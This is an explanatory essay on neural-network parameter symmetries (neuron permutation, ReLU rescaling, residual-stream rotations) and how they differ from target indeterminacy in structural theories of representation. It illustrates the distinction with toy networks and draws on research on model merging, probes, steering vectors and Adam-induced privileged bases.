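# Symmetries of neural networks and indeterminacy in what they represent

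## How a network is written down and what it represents

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function does something useful, like naming a handwritten digit or continuing a sentence. The network computes intermediate numbers between its input and output, and researchers often claim that some of these numbers represent things such as a colour, a date or the subject of a verb.

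Two facts complicate claims about what a network represents. First, many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same function, so the intermediate numbers could have been different without changing what the network does. Second, if an internal pattern represents a thing by sharing its structure, the pattern may share that structure with several things. Either fact can make it seem impossible to say what a network represents, but the two are separate, and people often use evidence about one to argue for a conclusion about the other.

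### Weights, activations and axes

A network with a single neuron between input and output multiplies the input by an incoming weight, applies a fixed nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight. A common nonlinear function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the incoming weight is 3, the outgoing weight is 4 and the input is 2, then the neuron's value, called its activation, is 6 and the network's output is 24. Activations depend on the input, even after training has fixed the weights.

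Real networks have layers of many neurons, and the activations of a layer form a list of numbers called an activation vector. The layer's state at a given moment is usually pictured as a point in an activation space with one axis for each neuron, so a layer of n neurons has an n-dimensional space (Williams, 2025, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*). Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have a vector called the residual stream that runs through the whole network. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output to it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the residual stream as a running sum of the outputs of all components so far.

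Writing a point as a list of numbers requires a set of axes, called a basis, and rotating the axes changes the list but not the point. A network's architecture or training may treat some axes differently from other directions, and those axes form a privileged basis. ReLU, for example, acts on each coordinate separately, so its result depends on the choice of axes. It turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) again.

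Now go back to the single neuron, double its incoming weight to 6 and halve its outgoing weight to 2. An input of 2 gives an activation of 12 where it used to give 6, and the output is still 24. The same holds for every other input, because ReLU passes a doubling straight through. In general, write f(x; w) for the output of a network with weights w on input x. A transformation g of the weights is a parameter symmetry when

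f(x; g(w)) = f(x; w) for every input x.

This is the strictest of several definitions surveyed in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025). Looser ones require only that the training error stay the same, or that the outputs agree on some of the data. Which weight changes preserve a network's function depends on its nonlinearity. ReLU allows any positive rescaling of a neuron. The S-shaped function tanh does not, but it allows flipping the signs of both a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. If two layers have no nonlinearity between them, one can multiply the first layer's weight matrix by any invertible matrix and the second layer's by its inverse, and the two cancel.

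A measurement can therefore pick up something unrelated to what the network learned. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states that if a quantity changes under an exact symmetry, it is a property of the particular parameters and not of the function. The size of the activation, 6 or 12, is such a quantity.

The doubling was a compensated change: it did not change the output because the outgoing weight made up for it. If the activation doubles but the outgoing weight stays at 4, the output rises to 48. This is an uncompensated change, which researchers usually want when they intervene on a running network because they are looking for an effect on the output.

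### Vehicles, targets and mirrored structure

On a paper map of Europe, dots stand for cities. The dots and their arrangement are the vehicle, which does the representing, and the cities are the target, which is what is represented (philosophers also speak of the vehicle's content). An assignment specifies which dot stands for which city, and the names printed beside the dots provide it. In a neural network, the vehicle might be the activity of one neuron or a direction in activation space, and it has no such label. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" for both vehicles and targets, sometimes meaning a component of the model and sometimes a property of the input, such as the presence of the Golden Gate Bridge. Using one word for both makes it easy to confuse the question of what a model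 represents with the question of which of its parts do the representing.

The names on a map work because people read them. Nobody reads the states of a rat's brain or a running network that way, so a theory of representation for brains and networks has to explain differently how states are assigned to what they represent. One popular answer starts from another feature of maps. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, notes that someone travelling from Paris to Berlin relies on both the dots, which correspond to cities, and the distances and connections between the dots, which correspond to those between the cities. On the structural view of representation, a vehicle represents a target at least partly because relations among the vehicle's states mirror relations in the target. The relations need not be of the same kind. Williams's main biological example is the place cells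 of the rat hippocampus, each of which is most active in one familiar location. Cells for adjacent places excite each other strongly, so the strength of connections in the brain mirrors nearness on the ground.

Isomorphism makes the idea of "mirroring" precise. *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) explains it with a group of acquaintances. If you draw a dot for each person and join two dots whenever the two people know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though ink lines are nothing like friendships. Suppose R is a relation among vehicle states and S is a relation in the target. An assignment a is an isomorphism if it pairs the vehicle states one-to-one with the elements of the target, leaving none out, and R(u, v) holds exactly when S(a(u), a(v)) holds. Many writers require only a homomorphism, a looser mapping that need not be one-to-one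 or cover the whole target.

Whether two things are isomorphic depends on which relations one chooses to preserve. *The Allegory of Isomorphism* (Isaac, 2019) points out that the whole numbers can be paired off with the fractions, but no pairing preserves their order, because there is always another fraction between any two.

A structure can also be isomorphic to itself in more than one way. In one of Newman's examples there are four people: A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, D knows A, and the remaining pairs are strangers. This can be drawn as four dots round a circle, with lines joining neighbours. If every name moves one place round, or the circle is reflected, all the lines are still correct. Such a mapping from a structure to itself is called an automorphism. Eight of the 24 ways to assign the four names to the dots match the acquaintances, so the lines alone don't determine which of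 the eight was intended. If the sizes of the dots also correspond to the people's ages, and no two people are the same age, only one assignment remains.

Newman wanted to show that a claim of shared structure conveys little by itself. Bertrand Russell had argued that structure is all we know of the external world, and Newman replied that this leaves us knowing almost nothing. Any four things, say a spoon, a stamp, a hill and a cloud, can be paired with A, B, C and D. If we count two of them as related whenever their partners know each other, the four things have the structure of the circle. The same method works for any structure and any collection with the right number of members, so when we learn that some relation or other gives a collection that structure, we learn only how many members it has. Excluding such made-up relations does not solve the problem, because Newman showed that ordinary,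 if trivial, relations can produce the same structure. He also argued that there is no way to pick out the "important" relations when nothing else is known about them. If mirroring were enough for representation, nearly everything would represent nearly everything else of the same size, and Williams warns of "radically indeterminate contents". Most defenders of the structural view therefore add that the system has to exploit the correspondence to get something done. The philosopher Nicholas Shea and Williams have each tried to define what this exploitation involves.

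Isaac thinks the objection is confused, because a sensible claim of isomorphism presupposes relations that were already there and some reason to expect the match, such as a mechanism that produces it. That is a fair reply to Newman's trick. Isaac also grants that the existence of a match is not enough by itself, and the argument for a further condition depends only on that point.

Computer scientists have run into the same difficulty in experimental work. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define a world model using a function from a network's activations to a simplified picture of the world. This function is close to what philosophers would call an assignment. Allowing any function would make the definition empty, because anything computed from the activations could then be called a model. So they allow only simple functions,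 such as linear ones. They also require that no equally simple function recover the same picture directly from the input, because otherwise the network need not have learned anything. These restrictions rule out many accidental matches but do not guarantee that only one match remains.

### Redrawing the vehicle and rereading it

Target indeterminacy occurs when the facts under consideration leave more than one assignment or target equally correct. The philosopher Robert Cummins, a leading defender of the structural view, illustrated one form of it with a toy car, an example Johnson (2002) discusses at length in *Structural Semantics*. The car gets through a maze with the help of a card that has a jagged slit in it. As the car rolls forward, its wheels pull the card along, and a pin in the slit works the steering. Left-hand grooves in the slit correspond to left turns in the maze, and right-hand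 grooves to right turns. Suppose we count only the order of the bends and which of them go opposite ways as structure. Then the slit fits the maze just as well if left-hand grooves stand for right turns and right-hand grooves for left ones. In this form of target indeterminacy, the card and the maze stay the same, and only the assignment between their elements changes.

The target can also change, since the card fits any other maze with the same sequence of turns. Johnson considers this the more serious problem and complains that Cummins deals only with the reshuffling. Cummins accepted that the card represents many things and explained the car's success by whether the maze it is supposed to get through is among them. Johnson doubts that this works, because if any isomorphism is enough to give the card its content, the theory cannot distinguish the good mapping from the mirror-image one.

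Suppose a mechanic turns the card over, so that every left-hand groove becomes a right-hand one, and also crosses the steering linkage, so that a pin moving right steers the wheels left. The car drives exactly as before. This is a compensated change, the mechanical counterpart of a parameter symmetry. If the mechanic turns the card over but does not cross the linkage, the car turns the wrong way at the first bend.

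The mechanic's job and the philosopher's puzzle are easy to confuse, in large part because both involve swapping left and right. The mechanic rebuilds the car, while the philosopher leaves it alone and asks what its card stands for. Let a(v) be the element of the target that vehicle state v stands for. Reshuffling replaces a(v) with s(a(v)), where s is an automorphism of the target. Putting in a different target replaces a(v) with t(a(v)), where t is an isomorphism from the old target to the new one. Neither changes the weights w or the states v. A parameter symmetry changes w to g(w), and may turn each state v into a new state p(v). The assignment can then change too, so that p(v) stands for whatever v stood for.

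Target indeterminacy also differs from ignorance. When the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats, they had good reason to think that the cells responded to something in the visual field, but they did not know what. Spots of light did not help them find out. Then, as Isaac recounts, somebody pushed a slide too far into the projector, a line moved across the cat's field of view, and a cell fired. The accident supplied a fact they had lacked. When a target is indeterminate, one can know every fact of the kind under consideration and still have two assignments that fit equally well, though facts of another kind may decide between them. The drawing of the four acquaintances leaves eight assignments open if only the lines count, but the person who drew it may well have had one in mind, and anyone able to ask could find out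 which. Facts about use or history can likewise settle what structure leaves open.

### Two mistaken inferences

People who confuse these freedoms tend to make one of two mistakes. One is to infer that the content is unsettled because the vehicle can be rewritten. If a printer doubles the size of a map and changes the scale bar to match, every distance on the sheet changes, but the map still clearly shows the same country. Similarly, the doubled neuron's activation could have been 12 instead of 6, so the number has no meaning apart from the weights applied to it. The neuron and those weights together may still represent something definite.

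Removing the freedom to rewrite a network does not settle what the network represents. Suppose a national standard fixes the scale, orientation and colours of every street plan, so that there is exactly one correct way to draw any town. If two towns had the same street grid, the same plan would fit both, and a stricter drawing standard would not distinguish them. To find out which town the plan shows, one would have to ask where the surveyors went, or which town people use it to get around.

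## Renumbering the hidden neurons of a small network

A network with two hidden neurons is big enough to show both freedoms in plain arithmetic. Two temperature sensors in different places supply the inputs x₁ and x₂, and the network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = 3·h₁ − h₂.

The first neuron responds when the first place is warmer, and the second responds when the second place is warmer. The active neuron's activation is the temperature difference in degrees. Suppose the output y sets the speed of a fan that blows air from the first place to the second, and negative values run it slowly in reverse. If the sensors read 5 and 2, the hidden state is (3, 0) and the output is 9.

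### Swapping the neurons

Swapping the two neurons along with their connections is a compensated change. The neuron that computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁) now comes first and keeps its outgoing weight of −1, so the output formula becomes y = −h₁ + 3·h₂. Readings of 5 and 2 now give the hidden state (0, 3), and the output is still 9.

The change is uncompensated if we exchange only the two activations while the network is running and keep the original weights. The outgoing weights then act on (0, 3), so y = 3·0 − 3 = −3 and the fan turns the wrong way. The original network also outputs −3 for readings of 2 and 5, so the intervention affects the fan exactly as if the temperatures of the two places had been swapped.

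The same reasoning covers any number of neurons. Write the hidden layer as h = σ(W₁x + b₁) and the output as y = W₂h + b₂. Here W₁ and W₂ are the matrices of incoming and outgoing weights, b₁ and b₂ are added constants (zero in the example), and σ applies one nonlinear function to every coordinate. A permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, reorders a list. Its transpose Pᵀ restores the old order, so PᵀP is the identity. Renumbering the neurons changes the weights like this:

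W₁ becomes PW₁, b₁ becomes Pb₁, and W₂ becomes W₂Pᵀ.

Since σ acts the same way on every coordinate, reordering the coordinates before applying σ gives the same result as reordering them afterwards. The new hidden state is therefore σ(PW₁x + Pb₁) = Ph. The new output is W₂PᵀPh + b₂ = W₂h + b₂, the same as before. Zhao and colleagues credit the observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who published it in 1990.

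In a deeper network each hidden layer can have its own P, but the sensors and outputs must stay in order because swapping them would change the function. Some internal lists of coordinates also have to be reordered together. *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026) presents a program that uses a network's code to find which lists can be reordered independently. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million weights, it finds 301 such lists with 56,064 coordinates in total. The whole residual stream is one list, because every layer adds to it and so all the layers must use the same order.

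A layer of n neurons can be ordered in n! ways, which is 2 for two neurons and about 3.6 million for ten. For a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) give a figure of 10³⁴⁹⁸ in *Git Re-Basin*, compared with roughly 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe. Training reaches one of these equivalent settings, and they write that which one is "determined only by random seed", the number that fixes the random choices made in training.

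Rescaling ReLU neurons and flipping the sign of tanh neurons give further equivalent settings. If the first neuron's incoming weights are multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weight is divided by 10, to 0.3, readings of 5 and 2 give the state (30, 0) and the output is still 9. A negative factor would fail because ReLU would turn the 3 into zero, and no later weight could recover it. Any positive factor works, so a ReLU layer has infinitely many equivalent settings. The sign flip works because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Counting reorderings, it gives a layer of n tanh neurons n!·2ⁿ equivalent settings, or 8 for two neurons. In both cases, the added constant must be multiplied by the same factor as the incoming weights, which is −1 for a sign flip.

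### The assignment moves with the states

Suppose that in the original network (3, 0) stands for the first place being three degrees warmer, and (0, 3) for the second place being three degrees warmer. Call this assignment a. Renumbering turns each state h into Ph, so define a new assignment a′ that gives Ph whatever a gave h:

a′(Ph) = a(h).

Readings of 5 and 2 used to produce (3, 0), which meant that the first place was warmer. They now produce (0, 3), which means the same thing under a′. For every pair of readings, the new state has the same content as the old one.

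Using a′ is justified, rather than an arbitrary choice made to get this result, because whatever justified the old assignment has moved as well. In the renumbered network, the second neuron is the one that responds to a warmer first place and speeds up the fan. If we kept the old assignment, so that (0, 3) still stood for a warmer second place, we would have to say that the network gets every unequal pair of readings backwards and yet always runs the fan correctly. Even the training history can be renumbered. If we renumber the initial weights and train on the same examples in the same order, ordinary gradient descent (which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error) ends at the renumbered version of the same final weights.

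This transport argument shows only that renumbering preserves whatever content the states had, so if their content was unsettled before, it stays unsettled. The argument also applies only to networks related by a symmetry, not to every pair that computes the same function, because two such networks can use different mechanisms.

A layer of n neurons has n! equivalent weight settings. In one setting of the example, (3, 0) goes with a warmer first place, and in the other it goes with a warmer second place. The network's function doesn't favour either setting. It is a mistake to infer that there are n! candidate contents and no fact about which is right, because a vehicle that can be rewritten can still have settled content.

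The premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. To show that a network's content is indeterminate, one has to keep the weights fixed and find two assignments that fit equally well. The argument instead involves changing the weights and finding one assignment for each version of the network.

The counting also leads to absurd results. A third neuron whose weights are all zero would have no effect on anything, yet adding it would raise the number of supposed candidates from 2 to 6. If rescaling counted too, even a single ReLU neuron would have infinitely many contents.

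### Temperature or brightness

Suppose the network is restored to its original form and connected to two light sensors instead, so that readings of 5 and 2 now measure brightness. The weights are the same, so the hidden state is still (3, 0) and the output is still 9. Larger activations still go with larger differences, and each neuron still goes with one direction, so the hidden states mirror differences in brightness just as well as they mirrored differences in temperature. If shared structure is all that counts, the network represents brightness just as well as temperature, which is called target indeterminacy.

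The rewired device is a different system because it has different sensors. So what a device represents depends on what its sensors respond to, what its output controls, and what the designer intended or the training process optimized for. A list of the weights includes none of these facts.

The same ambiguity can arise without rewiring. Suppose the original thermometers are in a greenhouse where sunlight does all the heating, so that the warmer place is always brighter by one unit per degree. The hidden states then track both quantities perfectly. No amount of data from the greenhouse would separate the two, but an engineer who knows that thermometers respond to heat could.

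Fixing the numbering and the scale of the neurons doesn't determine what the example network represents. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* describes a procedure for picking one network from each family of rescaled networks by fixing the balance between each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. If we also require the neuron with the largest outgoing weight to come first, the example can no longer be renumbered or rescaled, but its states still fit temperature and brightness equally well.

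The two freedoms come closer to mixing in a variant of the network where both outgoing weights are 3. The fan speed then depends only on the size of the difference, not its direction, so exchanging the activations without changing the weights leaves the output the same. From the output alone, (3, 0) could mean that either the first place or the second is warmer. The incoming connections resolve this ambiguity, because only a warmer first place activates the first neuron. The ambiguity about the output comes from the equal weights, since the original network also has two renumberings but doesn't have this ambiguity.

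### Matching neurons across separately trained networks

Renumbering neurons is useful when combining networks by averaging their weights. Suppose we average the example network with its renumbered copy. The first neuron's incoming weights are (1, −1) in one network and (−1, 1) in the other, so they average to zero, as do the second neuron's. The averaged network therefore outputs zero for every input, even though both networks compute the same function. If we undo the renumbering before averaging, we get the example network back.

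Ainsworth and colleagues applied this idea to networks that had started from different random weights and so were not exact copies. One of their methods runs the same data through both networks and pairs the neurons with the most similar activations. Another, weight matching, needs no data. It pairs neurons with similar incoming and outgoing weights, going through the layers repeatedly until the pairing stops improving. They measured success by the loss barrier, which is the most the error rises along a straight line from one network's weights to the other's. For wide image-recognition networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, renumbering reduced the barrier to zero. On the much larger ImageNet collection, it cut the barrier by 67%. Renumbering worked much less well for narrow networks, and they also constructed a pair of solutions for which no renumbering removes the barrier.

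Renumbering alone does not remove the barrier between transformers. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and found a barrier of 1.69 with plain averaging. Permutations alone reduced it to 0.45, and adding rotations of the residual stream reduced it to zero. For small language models of the GPT-2 type, the corresponding figures were 4.35, 1.58 and 0.41.

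Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied the approach to much larger published models. For the language model Pythia-1B, plain averaging gave a barrier of 4.60, and weight matching was slightly worse at 4.75. Their own method, which adjusts both networks to reduce the error along the line between them, lowered the barrier to 0.23. It kept the pairing of neurons from weight matching unchanged, so the whole improvement came from continuous changes such as rotations. The barrier remained much higher for a larger model, OLMo-7B.

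A successful merge does not prove that the paired neurons do the same job. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) found that very wide networks merge well without any matching, and even after random renumbering, as long as the overall confidence of the merged network's outputs is corrected. In one image network sixteen times the usual width, merging lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points without matching and by 7.0 with weight matching. The merged network behaves like a vote between the two originals because both computations run in the same neurons with little interference.

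In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) looked for a renumbering that gives each network's activations as little effect as possible through the other's outgoing weights. They used it to merge a network that recognises handwritten digits with one that recognises clothing. They also merged networks trained on separate halves of the CIFAR-10 classes, and one of these merged networks reached 83.25% accuracy, against 79.51% for averaging the two original networks' outputs. Weight matching did worse than plain averaging in all of these tests. A merge can therefore succeed when the neurons that share a number have unrelated functions.

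Comparing responses directly gives better evidence that two neurons correspond. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) ran about 10 million tokens (words and pieces of words) through pairs of language models with up to roughly 30 billion weights. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most correlated counterpart. Correlation is a sensible measure here because neither renumbering nor positive rescaling affects it. The number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so a hundredfold increase in neurons brings only 10 to 25 times as many matches, and the share of neurons that match shrinks. When the team shuffled the text positions for one model, so that the two models' responses no longer lined up, only about 20 to 100 matches remained.

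Some of the matched neurons are very specific. One of them, used to filter a collection of code in several languages, picked out the JavaScript with a score of 0.98 out of 1. This is good evidence about what the neuron responds to, but matching neurons by their responses cannot resolve target indeterminacy in general. If the thermometer network and the light-sensor network received the same numbers, each neuron would match its counterpart with a correlation of 1, and that would not show whether either network represents temperature or brightness.

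### Claims that depend on a number or a scale

The symmetries do rule out some claims. "Neuron 17 represents warmth" is a reasonable statement about one particular file of weights but not about a kind of network, because the number only gives the neuron's position in a list, and another training run could put the same neuron at number 402. We also can't infer from neurons 17 and 18 being adjacent in the list that they represent related things.

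Raw scale is also an unreliable guide, as the example of the doubled neuron showed earlier, and with tanh even the sign is arbitrary. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* shows that a standard method of estimating the uncertainty of a network's predictions wrongly gives different answers for networks with identical outputs.

Scale does matter for some other questions, such as how the network would change with further training, because rescaling a ReLU neuron changes how steeply the error depends on each of its weights. But claims about what a finished network does with its inputs can safely rest only on quantities that are the same in every renumbered or rescaled version. For example, with readings of 5 and 2, deleting the neuron that responds to a warmer first place changes the output from 9 to 0, whether that neuron comes first or second and whether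 its activation was 3 or 30.

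## Rotating the residual stream of a transformer

In a hidden layer, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so we can do little more than renumber, rescale or flip the neurons without changing what the network computes. No such function acts on the coordinates of the residual stream. Layers write to the stream by adding vectors, and read from it by normalising it and multiplying by a matrix, so we can mix its coordinates together as well as reorder them.

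### Deriving the symmetry

Write x for the stream's current vector, which has d coordinates. A reading matrix W_r turns x into a layer's input, and a writing matrix W_w turns the layer's result into a vector that the network adds to the stream. With a nonlinear function σ between them, and leaving normalisation aside for the moment, the layer changes x into

x + W_w σ(W_r x).

Let R be the matrix of a rotation or reflection. Its transpose undoes it, so RᵀR is the identity. Now make these replacements:

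x becomes Rx, W_w becomes RW_w, and W_r becomes W_rRᵀ.

The layer's input is now W_rRᵀRx, which equals W_r x, so every neuron in the layer has the same activation as before. The new writing matrix rotates the result, and the sum is

Rx + RW_w σ(W_r x) = R(x + W_w σ(W_r x)).

The stream leaves the layer as R times its old value, and the same steps apply to the next layer. Attention layers also read and write through matrices, so they need the same replacements. An embedding matrix at the start of the network writes a vector for each token, and another matrix at the end reads the stream to score every possible next token. The Rᵀ in that final matrix cancels the R in the stream. All the layers have to use the same R because they add to the same vector. *ARO* (2026) states the result for any rotation or reflection, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) credits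 it to Ashkboos and colleagues, who used it in 2024 to make language models smaller.

Suppose a residual stream has two coordinates, and the token "France" writes (1, 0) to it while "Japan" writes (0, 1). The score for "Paris" is the first coordinate, and the score for "Tokyo" is the second. A quarter turn sends (a, b) to (−b, a), so "France" now writes (0, 1) and "Japan" writes (−1, 0). The Paris score becomes the second coordinate, and the Tokyo score becomes the first with its sign reversed. "France" still gives Paris a score of 1 and Tokyo a score of 0.

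### What normalisation permits

Without normalisation, the same steps would work with any invertible matrix M in place of R, if the reading matrices used the inverse of M. Normalisation rules out most of these matrices. Many current language models, including the Llama and Qwen families, apply RMSNorm before a layer reads the stream. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which equals the vector's length divided by √d. A rotation or reflection preserves length, so RMSNorm(Rx) = R·RMSNorm(x) and the derivation still holds.

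Stretching the stream along one axis can change the lengths of vectors by different factors. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, but doubling the first coordinate turns them into (6, 4) and (8, 3), with lengths of about 7.2 and 8.5. RMSNorm then divides them by different amounts, and no single reading matrix can correct for both. Zhao and colleagues show more generally that a function allows rotations and reflections if it rescales a vector by an amount that depends only on the vector's length. Li and Shen add that we can also multiply everything in the stream by the same positive number, since RMSNorm removes any overall scale.

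RMSNorm usually has a further step, which multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, called a gain. Rotating before this step generally gives a different result from rotating after it. For example, gains of 2 and 1 turn (1, 0) into (2, 0), and a quarter turn then gives (0, 2). If the quarter turn comes first, the gains multiply (0, 1) instead and leave it unchanged. We can allow every rotation again by merging the gains into the next reading matrix, which is possible because both are plain multiplications. If we keep the gains separate, the only rotations or reflections we can still use are those that reorder the coordinates or flip their signs. Sweeney (2026) proved this in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* for networks in which no two coordinates have the same gains throughout. All five published models that Sweeney checked meet this condition.

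The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates from each one. This singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1) and rules out flipping the signs of individual coordinates, because that would change the average. With a separate gain for each coordinate, we can only reorder the coordinates or flip all of them at once. When Sweeney flipped individual signs in GPT-2, the output scores changed by as much as 105.8. Permitted changes to seven other models changed their output scores by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error.

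We can also make mean subtraction unnecessary by adjusting the writing matrices so that they only write vectors whose coordinates average zero. Subtracting the mean then changes nothing, and LayerNorm reduces to RMSNorm. Theus and colleagues relied on this rewriting when they rotated the streams of the transformers they merged. So gains and mean subtraction restrict the symmetries only for a particular way of storing the weights, and the same function can be stored in a way that allows every rotation.

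### Moving probes and steering vectors

Researchers often use their own vectors to read or modify the stream. A linear probe is a vector p whose dot product with x tests for some feature. To change the model's behaviour in some way, they can add a steering vector v to x while the model runs. Neither vector is part of the model, so rotating the model's weights doesn't change p or v.

In the two-coordinate example, p = (1, 0) is a good probe for France because it gives 1 for "France" and 0 for "Japan". On the rotated model it gives 0 for "France" and −1 for "Japan", so it no longer detects France. Rotating the probe to (0, 1) restores the original readings. In general, (Rp)·(Rx) = p·x, so rotating the probe with the model preserves its readings.

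Steering also gives the same scores if we rotate the steering vector together with the weights, which is a compensated change. In the original model, adding v = (2, 0) to the state for "Japan" gives (2, 1), so Paris scores 2 and Tokyo scores 1. In the rotated model, the state for "Japan" is (−1, 0), and adding the rotated vector (0, 2) gives (−1, 2) and the same two scores. Adding the old vector (2, 0) instead gives (1, 0), so Paris scores 0 and Tokyo scores −1. This is a different intervention, because it lowers Tokyo's score by 2 and leaves Paris's unchanged.

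Sweeney tested this on real models using reorderings and sign flips. Steering vectors for sentiment, flattery and refusal in the language model TinyLlama kept their effects to within 0.00003 when Sweeney transformed them along with the model, although the lists of their ten largest coordinates before and after barely overlapped. Sweeney also transformed an add-on set of weights that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. It scored 94.5% on its original model and 94.4% after the correct transformation. When Sweeney applied the new order but not the sign flips, it scored 52.3%, no better than the model without the add-on.

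### A direction for France

Any direction in the residual stream could have carried France, because some rotation takes the France direction to it and the rotated network produces the same outputs. In the example, (0, 1) carries Japan in the original model and France in the rotated one. Someone might argue from this that nothing settles what a particular direction means.

But a question about what (0, 1) means in the original model concerns only that model. There, the token "Japan" adds a vector in that direction, the Tokyo score depends on it, and adding more of it raises the score. The weights fix all of this. Counting rotations as rival contents is the same mistake as counting renumberings of hidden neurons that way, except that there are infinitely many rotations and only n! orderings.

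A genuine indeterminacy would have to remain when the weights are fixed, as it did with temperature and brightness in the greenhouse. Suppose a model's training data included France only through its name. The direction would then track the country and the word "France" equally well, and fixing the axes would not determine which of them it represents.

### Coordinates that stand out

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If features can lie along any direction, no coordinate should stand out like this, because a typical feature should lie at an angle to all the axes and contribute only about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates, or roughly 3% when d is 1,280. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates what breaks the symmetry.

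The model studied had 200 million weights and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. A coordinate counted as an outlier if it ever went above 6 or below −6 on a test batch of about 131,000 tokens. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 outliers.

Because any such threshold is arbitrary, they also used kurtosis, which measures how strongly a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. The kurtosis of an activation vector is calculated by subtracting the mean of its coordinates from each one, dividing by their standard deviation, raising the results to the fourth power and averaging them. Numbers drawn from a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3, while a vector with a single non-zero coordinate out of 1,280 has a kurtosis of almost 1,280. The coordinates of a randomly oriented vector in many dimensions look like draws from a bell curve, so a stream without privileged axes should give about 3.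 The model's values were far higher, but dropped to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activations. A value well above 3 indicates a privileged basis, but a value of 3 does not rule one out, since features with bell-shaped activations would also produce it.

Something in the model or its training therefore had to treat the axes differently. LayerNorm was an obvious candidate, so the team trained a model without mean subtraction and with one gain shared by all coordinates. Its outliers were, if anything, more extreme. Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which might favour keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, they rotated all the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream in the modified model. The model's error changed by less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds,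 so the trained model did not depend on its axes.

They then built rotations into training. In one run, the network applied a fixed random rotation every time a layer read the stream and undid it every time a layer wrote. The layers still computed in one shared set of axes, but the stream between them used another. The model trained as well as the original. Its stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, while the rotated vectors that reached the layers had tails as heavy as before. In another run, every read and every write had its own random rotation, so no two layers shared axes. That model also trained well, and its outliers almost disappeared even inside the layers. The outliers therefore seem to build up when many layers work in the same axes, and a network can train well without them. By elimination, the team provisionally attributed the outliers to Adam, the optimizer used to train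 the models.

### Adam and other optimizers

Adam gives every weight its own step size. It keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of each weight's gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), gradient descent takes a step in proportion to (3, 1), but Adam takes one in proportion to (1, 1). Now suppose we rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83). Gradient descent still takes the same step as before, but Adam again steps along (1, 1) in the new axes, which is (1.41, 0) in the old ones.

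Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces the difference to Adam's squaring of the gradient entries. Squaring the entries and then reordering them gives the same result as reordering first, and squaring removes signs, so reorderings and sign flips don't affect training with Adam, but other rotations do. Singh trained pairs of transformers that started as exactly the same function, with the coordinates inside their attention heads rotated relative to each other. Under Adam, the two models diverged from the first step, and by the end of training the matrix products that determine where the heads attend differed by 56%. Under gradient descent, the models stayed together up to rounding error.

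This shows that Adam can favour the axes, but not that it produces the outliers. Swapping the optimizer is a more direct test. In *From Attention to Activation* (2024), language models trained with Adam reached a kurtosis of 140. Those trained with RMSProp, which also adjusts each weight separately, reached 70, and those trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not, reached about 3. This supports the provisional explanation. But the SGD model also learned most slowly and ended with the highest error, so the models differed in quality as well as in optimizer.

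SGD is too slow for training large language models, so Muon, a newer optimizer that keeps up with Adam, is a better comparison. Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. It factors the gradient matrix into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ holds the singular values, and uses UVᵀ as the step. Muon alone does not remove the outliers, even though its step rotates with the coordinates. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) was 1,819 with Adam and still 1,575 with Muon.

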